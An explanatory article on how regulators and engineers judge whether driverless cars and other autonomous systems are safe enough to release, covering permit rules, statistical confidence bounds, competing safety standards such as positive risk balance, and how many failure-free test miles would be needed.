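# How much evidence of safety is enough before autonomous systems are released to the public

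## What has to be shown, and the kinds of evidence that can show it

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are a familiar example. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, reports more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week across four US states. A newer example is general-purpose AI, which people can use for a very wide range of tasks, including some its developer did not foresee. Both put people at risk without their agreement, such as a cyclist riding next to a driverless car, so somebody has to judge before release whether the evidence of safety is good enough.

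No settled method exists for making that judgement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists and calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. It lists several open problems, including how to supply evidence adequate for certification and public confidence. Cars are the better place to start, because regulators already make this decision about them under published rules.

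Nevada set two quite different limits on Tesla's robotaxis within a month. Tesla applied in June 2026 to run up to 5,000 of them in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, an interim order of 27 July allowed ten cars, on the Strip corridor only, with no passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. On 20 August the Nevada Transportation Authority, which had issued that order, approved up to 5,000 cars across the county for the first twelve months. *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026), which announced the approval, lists conditions on insurance, inspection and crash reporting but gives no crash rates or test mileage, so an outsider cannot tell from it what evidence, if any, changed between the two orders.

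### Where the car may drive, and what it will meet there

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its maker intends it to operate. The legal definition in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also covers time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features.

The domain that the DMV approved for Waymo in November 2025 covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways within mapped parts of Northern and Southern California. It includes every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it should reach what the regulation calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

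A domain lists the permitted conditions but not how often each one occurs. An official also needs the deployment distribution, which is the set of situations a system will meet in use, each with its probability. Two cities can have identical domains but differ a good deal in their fog, cyclists and roadworks. Rare situations are a particular difficulty. Waymo's description of its domain does not mention lane closures or power cuts, so both fall inside it by default, and both have since caused problems. When the San Diego transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion, it cited the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 and warned that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys. Construction zones led to a ban, described below.

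The distribution also depends partly on the car. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separates conditions that don't depend on the system, such as weather, from conditions that respond to it, such as a person actively trying to defeat its safety measures. It suggests treating the responsive ones as adversaries and evaluating the system in the reasonable worst case. So even a very large set of recordings of ordinary traffic shows the conditions human drivers meet, which may differ a little from those a driverless car would meet.

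### Residual risk, and confidence in an estimate of it

Residual risk is the probability of failure, or the expected harm, that remains over the deployment distribution. He and colleagues write it as an average:

residual risk = E[ f(x) ], where x follows P(x; φ, π)

Here x is one situation, a short sequence of events such as the car approaching a junction and a cyclist coming up on its right. The function f(x) equals 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. P is the deployment distribution. φ (phi) stands for how the car behaves, and π (pi, here not the number) stands for how its surroundings behave, including roads, weather and other people. E is the average over situations, weighted by their probability.

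Because f(x) is either 0 or 1, the average is the chance of failure in a situation picked at random from those the car will meet. If the car fails in two of every million such situations, the residual risk is 0.000002. Replacing the 1 with a measure of the failure's severity gives the expected harm. Each figure needs a unit, because the risks per junction, per trip and per mile are different numbers.

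The formula helps distinguish the effects of different restrictions. Keeping cars off freeways removes a group of situations from P without changing f(x). A cap on fleet size changes neither, so the risk per trip stays the same, but it limits the total number of failures. If each car makes the same number of trips, 5,000 cars will produce 500 times as many failures a day as ten. Permits look weakest at controlling software updates, which can change f(x) in every situation at once. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs new approval to add an area, a road type or a vehicle model, to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, to change its hours or level of automation, or to drop a declared restriction. The list does not include software releases that do none of these things.

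A car can also have a good average safety record while failing repeatedly in one small class of situations. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles. On 11 November 2026 the DMV nevertheless barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, though not from surface streets, because they kept entering closed construction zones and earlier fixes had not stopped it. Waymo and the DMV can both be right, because these failures are only a small part of what the average covers. An official who asks only for the average will therefore miss them.

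Testers can't observe residual risk directly, so they estimate it, and each estimate comes with a confidence level that people often confuse with the risk itself. Suppose a car goes through 300 situations drawn at random from its deployment distribution and fails in none. If its true probability of failure were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1%. In the general formula given by He et al., the confidence that the failure rate is below ε after N passes in a row is 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

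In that statement, 1% is the bound on the car's failure rate, and 95% is the confidence level, meaning how often the statistical method gives a correct bound when testers apply it repeatedly. A tester who works this way will publish a wrong bound at most about one time in twenty. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular car is safe. The same 300 passes also support a stronger claim, that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but with only 26% confidence, so a report of the result needs to include both the bound and its confidence level. The calculation holds only if the 300 situations were drawn independently from the real deployment distribution, so 300 passes on a test track on sunny mornings provide no evidence about how the car performs in fog.

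### Testing, proving safety outright, and proving a bound

He and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, distinguish three things a developer might be trying to do. Their paper argues for a research direction and presents no finished system, but the distinction is useful whether or not one agrees with that direction.

The most common aim is to estimate the risk by testing, or empirical evaluation. The developer runs n tests and divides the number of failures by n. This is inexpensive in a simulator, but the simulated car and world are both approximations, so the result may understate the real risk. Farrell and colleagues describe a small example from another field. Engineers working on a robot arm that grasps space debris checked its requirements in simulation and then on a physical testbed, and some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the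 limits of the hardware. Testing on real roads removes the approximation, but it is expensive and slow, and it puts real people at risk.

A much more ambitious aim is to prove that no failure can occur, meaning that f(x) = 0 for every situation x. He and colleagues call this provable deterministic safety. It has worked for simple systems in simple surroundings. For a car in a city, the computation becomes too large to carry out, and the proofs become conservative, treating many harmless states as dangerous in order to cover every case. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody can yet prove that an autonomous vehicle will never crash in real traffic.

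What the paper recommends lies between these. Provable probabilistic safety means proving that the residual risk is below a threshold θ (theta) fixed in advance, and then lowering θ as the system improves. Some failures remain possible, provided they are rare enough. The proposed method splits the situations in two. For a region that formal methods can handle, the developer proves that no failure occurs. For everything else, the developer adds up four quantities and checks that the total is below θ:

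- the failure rate measured in the sampled tests;
- the statistical error that comes from having sampled only some situations;
- the error from differences between the simulated car and the real one;
- the error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

The approach is mathematically sound, because the true risk cannot exceed the estimate plus the sum of all its errors. It is also a better checklist than most, because it forces a developer to put a figure on the gap between simulator and street. The difficulty is that calculating the last two items exactly would require the real distribution, which nobody has, and He and colleagues accept that both are hard to measure. In practice, "provable" would therefore mean "proved, if these two error bounds are right", and the bounds would have to come from driving on real roads. The aim still seems the closest of the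 three to what an official needs, since the law in places like California requires the absence of unreasonable risk, not all risk. But the work is unfinished for cars on open roads, and no company can yet include a complete proof in an application.

The main kinds of evidence fit into this scheme at different points. Miles driven on public roads provide an estimate of the risk under real conditions, and enough of them without a failure also bound it. Simulation estimates the same quantity faster and can make rare events common, but it introduces both modelling errors. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around predictions that holds with a chosen probability. It usually bounds the error of one component, such as a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and so provides part of a probabilistic guarantee for the whole car. Formal proofs show that a system, or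 more often a mathematical model of it, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Scenario tests measure f(x) for situations that somebody chose and described in advance, and they cannot produce an average without a probability for each situation.

### Who decides

Governments grant permission in three main ways, and the choice affects how much evidence has to exist before the first passenger gets in.

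Under California's permit system, a company must apply and wait for approval. Makers of ordinary cars must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. Makers of heavy trucks must certify a million, half of them with nobody in the driver's seat. The company defines the domain itself and certifies that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. It also submits a description of its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and declares that it has concluded from its own tests that the vehicles are safe. The DMV must approve a complete application if testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The regulatory article sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". If the DMV refuses, the company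 can ask for a hearing. If it approves, it may later restrict the fleet, area, road types, weather or hours, or require a test driver in the car.

Few companies get past testing with a driver. An analysis for the California State Assembly counted 36 companies permitted to test with a driver and six permitted to test without one. Cruise had lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

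Even within one state, the decision may belong to more than one agency. In California, the DMV decides whether the cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the most recent approval, on 14 August, for an expansion that includes San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo had started with San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in 2023, then added parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and San José in 2025. Commission staff examined matters such as how riders reach support and how the company prevents unaccompanied children from riding. They set aside San Diego's protests on the grounds that the safety of the cars on public roads was a question for the DMV and local control was a question for a separate rulemaking.

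Britain has had a permit route for driverless taxis since May 2026. London's first robotaxi service, which runs Wayve's cars on Uber, instead operates under private hire licences, which require a human in the driver's seat (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

Type approval, the normal route for new vehicles in the European Union, applies to a vehicle's design. An authority examines documents and sample vehicles, and if it approves the type, the maker may sell every vehicle that conforms to it. This works well for brakes and headlamps, but for driving software it raises the question of how much an update can change before the car is no longer the type that the authority examined.

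The US federal government relies on self-certification. The maker declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, sells it without prior approval, and must recall it if a safety defect comes to light. A vehicle without a feature that the standards assume, such as a steering wheel, can still need clearance from the regulator first. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports one such clearance in July. But most of the evidence under this system comes from public roads after release. In June 2026, for example, before California's ban, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway service later that year.

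The routes also overlap. California issues a deployment permit only if the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal standards or proves that they have a federal exemption. The state requires a copy of any federal defect report on the day the company files it, and it can immediately suspend the permit for vehicles under an open recall of their driving system.

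## Deciding how safe is safe enough

Testing can show that a car's residual risk is probably below some figure. Whether that figure is low enough depends on how much risk people should have to accept and what they get in return. Deciding this means choosing the threshold θ in the scheme of He and colleagues. There are at least five standards for making that choice, and they lead to different decisions in real cases, so an official who waits for the results before choosing a standard can justify almost any decision.

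A hypothetical fleet shows where they disagree. Suppose the million people in a region drive 10 billion miles a year, and 100 of them die on the roads, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. Driverless cars then replace every human driver, and annual deaths fall to 50, 10 in vehicles and 40 on foot. Total deaths have halved, but pedestrian deaths have doubled. The example is adapted from *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, of the University of Miami's law school.

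### Five standards applied to one fleet

Positive risk balance is the requirement that a system cause no more harm overall than the humans it replaces. The fleet passes because 50 is less than 100, regardless of who the 50 are. The car industry usually takes the idea from a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission. Koopman and Widen point out that the report also set conditions that get less attention, such as a ban on choosing victims by their personal characteristics.

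Passing also depends on the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. In slides titled *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) puts the share of US road deaths that involve alcohol or other impairment at 28%. Deaths per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between states, and 60-year-old drivers are about 3.5 times as safe as 16-year-olds. If the share of deaths involving impairment were the same in the invented region, unimpaired drivers would account for about 72 of the 100 deaths while driving nearly all the miles. A fleet that killed 85 people a year would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than an unimpaired one.

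Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with those vehicles than without them. The government published draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and according to BIBA, the British insurance brokers' association, the final version is due before Parliament in 2027. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect early that year, uses nearly the same wording.

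The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to emergency services, and set no numerical target. The government says it left one out because early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, local crash data are patchy, and crash figures arrive after the decision to authorise. A car that habitually broke traffic rules should therefore fail however few people it hurt, and one with almost no crash record could pass before anyone could show that it had a positive risk balance.

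The government assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will have careful drivers' crash rates. This is a weak point because a driving examiner can assume a lot about a human candidate that nobody can assume about software. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the articulated bus it was following because it tracked the front half and ignored the back half, a fault few examiners would think to check for.

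The invented fleet meets the Act's second aim, because the roads are safer overall. It would probably fail the draft principle against "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". But the minister would have room for judgement, because the draft doesn't define "disproportionate" and calls for particular regard to the principles. The minister might also learn of the 40 pedestrian deaths too late, since they would show up only in the annual monitoring after release.

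The main international safety standards for cars use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", and California's permit rule is similar. ISO 26262, which covers failures of vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, describes a gap between such concepts and criteria that engineers can apply. A companion standard, ISO 21448, offers several approaches to fill that gap. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists positive risk balance and reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable among them. An official who reads that a car poses no unreasonable risk should therefore ask which of these approaches the company used.

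In practice, engineers and regulators mostly apply the phrase to one hazard at a time. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require a figure for the vehicle's total risk, and that the US car safety regulator looks for a specific defect or a pattern of losses. This approach catches problems that an average hides, as with Waymo's cars and the freeway construction zones, but it can miss a fleet that is bad on average. In the essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. The roads might well become more dangerous, but there might be no particular fault to recall. For the invented fleet, the outcome depends on what causes the extra pedestrian deaths. Often failing to see people in dark clothing would be a defect, but if the deaths have nothing in common, the fleet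 could pass a review of individual hazards.

A fixed safety threshold requires no comparison with human drivers. He et al. mention thresholds of 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects. If the region's cars average 25 mph, their 10 billion miles a year take 400 million hours, and a limit of 10^-9 deaths per hour would allow 0.4 deaths a year. The driverless fleet would cause 125 times that many deaths, but refusing it for missing the limit would leave human drivers on the road, who cause 250 times that many.

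The aviation figure, though, applies separately to each failure condition that would be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. Certification guidance for airliners starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. It then divides the resulting rate of 10^-7 per hour among an assumed hundred failure conditions. If the invented fleet were allowed the whole 10^-7, it could cause 40 deaths a year, and its 50 would be 10 over the limit. Applying the limit for one failure condition to the whole fleet therefore makes a 'marginal' result look hopeless. A fixed rate can also be too lax, because it would allow a robotaxi service to replace a safer railway as long as the cars stayed under the limit.

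Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable means making improvements until the burden of the next one would far outweigh its benefit. British regulators combine this with fixed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10^-6 is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to show that further reductions aren't reasonable. Suppose slower driving near unlit crossings would prevent 15 of the fleet's 40 pedestrian deaths and add a minute to the average trip. The company would have to slow its cars or explain why avoiding the delay matters more than preventing those deaths, whereas under positive risk balance it could ignore the option. But if no affordable fix exists, this standard may allow all 40 deaths. The company also knows the costs better than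 anyone else, so the official needs an independent estimate of them.

### Whether waiting costs lives

A strict standard delays release, and delay can kill people too. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by comparing releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

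RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises two of 500 scenarios. In one, US consumers can buy autonomous cars in 2020. The cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040, cover 80% of miles after 30 years, and save 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

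These results depend on the pace of adoption and improvement, which the user sets before the model calculates the resulting deaths (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). A much simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter most. It assumes that there would be 40,000 road deaths a year without driverless cars and that adoption and safety rise in straight lines over RAND's periods. Its totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND also assumes growing traffic, but the ratio between its early-release and late-release totals is nearly the same.

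| What happens | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% safer in 2035 | 840,000 |
| The same, but reaching 90% safer only in 2040 | 820,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Release in 2020, a halt in 2025, and a restart in 2045 at 90% safer | 300,000 |
| Release in 2020, with no improvement beyond 10% safer | 100,000 |

In this calculation, early release saves lives mainly because adoption starts 20 years sooner. Faster learning on public roads, a common argument for early release, matters far less. Delaying that learning by five years reduces the 840,000 lives saved by only 20,000, because few people own the cars in the early years. The cars do have to become much safer eventually, but that improvement doesn't have to come from early release.

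A long halt reverses the result. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry, and she placed the right answer somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND also discloses that her spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work.)

The argument is convincing against a demand for near-perfection. It is much less useful to an official deciding whether one city should wait six months for better evidence, because a delay that short may hardly affect national adoption. It also depends on being able to tell when a car is 10% safer, and RAND acknowledged that no accepted method existed for that. The model counts total deaths, so the invented fleet would score better despite the extra pedestrian deaths.

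### Who bears the risk, and how the car behaves

Koopman accepts positive risk balance as a minimum and argues that a fleet must meet several other conditions as well, with no trading of one against another. His list includes:

- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users;
- defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's;
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence;
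- compliance with road rules, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them;
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall;
- conformity with the industry's safety standards;
- no worsening of transport safety as a whole, for example by drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains.

The first condition rules out the invented fleet. Koopman gives a more extreme example, in which US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. The public would surely reject that outcome, as he expects. But what people reject isn't always wrong, and consent is the better argument. Passengers choose the car and benefit from it. In the invented region, 70 fewer passengers die each year, but 20 more pedestrians do, and pedestrians never agreed to the exchange.

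Refusing the fleet would also lead to deaths, because the 70 people would then die in ordinary cars. Koopman concedes that his conditions may save fewer lives at first. This is easier to accept when the company can fix the problem, so the sensible response to the invented fleet is usually to restrict it, for example to lower speeds where people walk, and to set a deadline for a repair. If no repair were possible, the choice would be much harder, and following his rule would mean refusing the fleet and losing a net 50 lives a year.

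If a fleet must not put any group at greater risk, an official should also name the groups in advance and say how large an increase in deaths counts. Suppose a fleet leaves the true risk unchanged for each of ten groups, and each group's deaths are equally likely to rise or fall from one year to the next, independently of the others. The chance that none of the ten shows a rise is then about 1 in 1,000, so the fleet would almost certainly fail if any increase counted.

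Koopman's conditions on behaviour apply even when nobody is hurt. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of a driving system that was programmed to let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They argue that people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine that breaks the law by design, even if a study found that rolling through stop signs reduced rear-end collisions. They also report that San Francisco's fire department counted 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively linked any of these incidents to an injury, but blocking a fire engine may delay its arrival at the next fire.

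Harmless violations also matter because deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for a long time before its death rate is informative, whereas bad driving shows up early. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction may do the same when a cyclist is crossing. Technical breaches that careful drivers also commit are weaker evidence of danger, which is why Koopman allows justified exceptions.

How automated vehicles behave also shapes public opinion. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman argue that crash statistics won't reassure people who see videos of robotaxis on light-rail tracks or passing stopped school buses.

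### How much risk people say they would accept

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a survey in which half of the respondents accepted a risk of 5 × 10^-7 deaths "per population", or one road death a year for every two million people. He and colleagues cite this figure as a crash rate, and write that autonomous vehicles could be ready for large-scale use once somebody proves their crash rate is below it. Most crashes kill nobody, so applying the number to crashes would make the limit far stricter than the one respondents accepted.

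The survey questioned 499 people in Tianjin, China, a convenience sample that doesn't represent the country. Each person answered a randomly assigned questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, so nobody compared the two directly. The questionnaire listed death rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million people a year and offered four answers, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers counted the two most favourable answers as acceptance and fitted a curve for each group to show how acceptance fell as the death rate rose.

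*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, a follow-up by Liu, Wang and Vincent, added 549 people in South Korea. Half of the respondents in China accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers and 0.5 from self-driving vehicles. In South Korea, the figures were 10 and 2.2. On average across several levels of acceptance, self-driving vehicles had to be 4.7 times as safe as human drivers in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea, which the paper summarises as four to five times.

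The absolute figures make a poor release threshold. The researchers used an estimate of 188 deaths per million for China's actual death rate, about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers, so those respondents were living with a risk they called unacceptable. In the invented region, the self-driving threshold would allow one death every two years, compared with 100 a year under human drivers. The ratio between the two groups' thresholds is more informative, because reluctance to accept any road death affects both groups' answers. The invented fleet is only twice as safe as human drivers, so it falls well short by that measure.

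A second test supports the ratio, though less firmly than the researchers suggest. They asked 273 Korean students to rate how acceptable the risk of a taxi ride was, from 1 to 10. A human driver of average safety scored 4.6 and an equally safe self-driving taxi scored 4.0. A self-driving taxi five times as safe, rated by 120 other people, also scored 4.6. The researchers didn't test two or three times as safe, so a smaller margin might also have closed the gap. Lower trust, rather than stronger fear and dread, statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of self-driving taxis.

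All these answers came from people who had no experience of driverless cars and had to judge very small probabilities. British evidence suggests that many people don't think about the question in numbers. In six workshops that the UK government commissioned for *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, participants gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, and more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of average driving. They described it mostly in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and one suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. A crash-rate target alone would therefore leave out much of what they expect from a safe driver.

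## Calculating how many failure-free miles would be enough

A limit on deaths or crashes is useful only if somebody can check whether a fleet meets it. The most direct check is failure-free testing, in which a system operates without a failure for long enough to show that its failure rate is below the limit. For road deaths, this takes hundreds of millions of miles, and more if somebody dies during the test.

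### From a death rate to a distance

The calculation is the same as for the 300 passes earlier, with miles in place of situations. If a fleet causes r deaths per mile and each mile is independent of the rest, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n. For a very small r, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. To claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is below r, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for n:

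e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives n = ln(20) / r, or about 3 / r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule to US roads. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. At 99% confidence, the fleet would need about 420 million miles, and at 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million.

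Comparing rates of more common events takes much less driving. Human drivers have 190 crashes per 100 million miles, according to police and other records, and 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse than they do. If a fleet drove California's required 50,000 test miles without a crash, testers could say with 95% confidence only that its crash rate was below about 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is about 32 times the human rate. Meeting the requirement therefore can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though it may show that the company has done some real testing.

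A test with one death can still provide enough evidence of safety, but it has to cover more miles. The chance of at most one death in n miles is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), and setting this to 5% gives 435 million miles. For at most two deaths, the term in brackets becomes 1 + rn + (rn)²/2, and the distance rises to 578 million miles. Each further death adds slightly fewer miles than the one before, and the added distance approaches 92 million miles, the average distance between deaths with human drivers.

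Before the test begins, the company has to choose how many deaths to allow. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but extends the test to 435 million miles after one death and to 578 million after a second. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance.

### Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers

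A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail this test. If its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, it has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers has a 74% chance. Failure-free testing therefore suits a company whose cars are far safer than human drivers, but cars that are only slightly safer will usually fail.

To detect a small improvement, testers have to count deaths and compare rates. If h is the human death rate and a is the fleet's true rate, the distance in RAND's calculation is

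n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

The number 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is safer. A fleet that is 20% safer would need to drive about 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but then the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet that is only 5% safer would need to drive 215 billion miles.

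| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate below human drivers', if the fleet is truly 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A successful test in the last row would show that the fleet is safer than human drivers, but not that it is at least 20% safer. Over the 11 billion miles, the fleet would kill about 99 people, compared with about 124 for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock treat the human fatality rate as a known constant, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would increase the distance required.

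RAND's estimates of how many years it would take to drive these distances have drawn criticism. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, quotes the software researcher Derek Jones, who asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Lorenzo Strigini, of City St George's, University of London, replied that RAND was considering evidence for allowing mass operation in the first place. Both points are fair. Waymo's 450,000 paid trips a week would cover more miles than RAND's fleet in the same time even if the average trip were a single mile, but Waymo could collect that evidence only after regulators had let it onto the roads.

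### Earlier results for aircraft software

Engineers had already faced this problem in aviation. In a message also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) regretted that RAND had cited neither of two 1993 papers that reached the same conclusion about critical software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10^-9. Its average time between failures would have to be about 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

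By the 3 / r rule, showing that a system meets the aviation limit of 10^-9 failures per hour requires three billion failure-free hours. Human drivers' death rate is much easier to test against because it is higher, about 2.7 × 10^-7 per hour at 25 mph. At that speed, the 275 million miles take 11 million hours, which a large fleet can accumulate. Applying the aviation limit to cars would therefore require about 270 times as much testing.

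Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. They fitted such a curve to each of six experimental programs. One curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures.

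Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied the same kind of extrapolation to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo data on how often a human took over from the software, and considered the method useful for planning tests. A follow-up paper argued against basing safety decisions directly on such a trend.

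A developer can also build several versions of a program and use the answer that most of them give. If three versions are each wrong once in a million runs and fail independently, two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. But separate teams can make the same mistake, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing for independence is no easier than testing the whole system. In one of their examples, the versions would fail together about once in 10^10 hours if they were independent, but the true rate is once in 10^7 hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure. A company faces the same problem if it multiplies the failure rates of a car's main driving system and its separate backup to estimate how often both will fail.

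The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describes an observer who starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another. After watching the system run for t hours without a failure, this observer should see an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to observe a billion failure-free hours first.

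### What belief before the test adds

Most assessors (the people who judge the evidence) know something about a system before the test, perhaps from simulations, design reviews or the record of an earlier model. With Bayesian statistics, they can express what they already believe as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. They then update those probabilities as results come in.

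A strong prior can reduce the testing needed, but then much of the conclusion comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who wants to conclude, after a test of only a thousand hours, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In the most favourable of their examples, the assessor had to put that chance at about 46% before the test, which raised it by only four percentage points.

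The shape of a prior also matters when there are few or no failures, and an assessor can rarely justify all of it. An assessor might have grounds for being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some figure, but none for how that 90% is spread. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such partial statements and uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least support to the claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to RAND's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor wants to be 95% sure that a fleet's death rate is no higher than human drivers', and is already 90% sure that it is at least a hundred times lower. If there are no deaths, the worst prior includes only two possibilities. It gives a 90% probability to the fleet being exactly a hundred times as safe as human drivers, which is the least safe it can be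 under the assessor's belief. It gives the remaining 10% to the fleet being barely worse than human drivers, because that kind of unsafe fleet is hardest to rule out with a failure-free test.

Before the test, the odds in favour of the safe fleet are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. The assessor wants 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9. If r is the human death rate and g is the safer fleet's rate, n miles without a death multiply the odds by e^((r − g)n). Solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The 95% here is the assessor's own probability that the fleet meets the limit, unlike RAND's 95%.

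| Prior belief that the fleet is 100 times as safe | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

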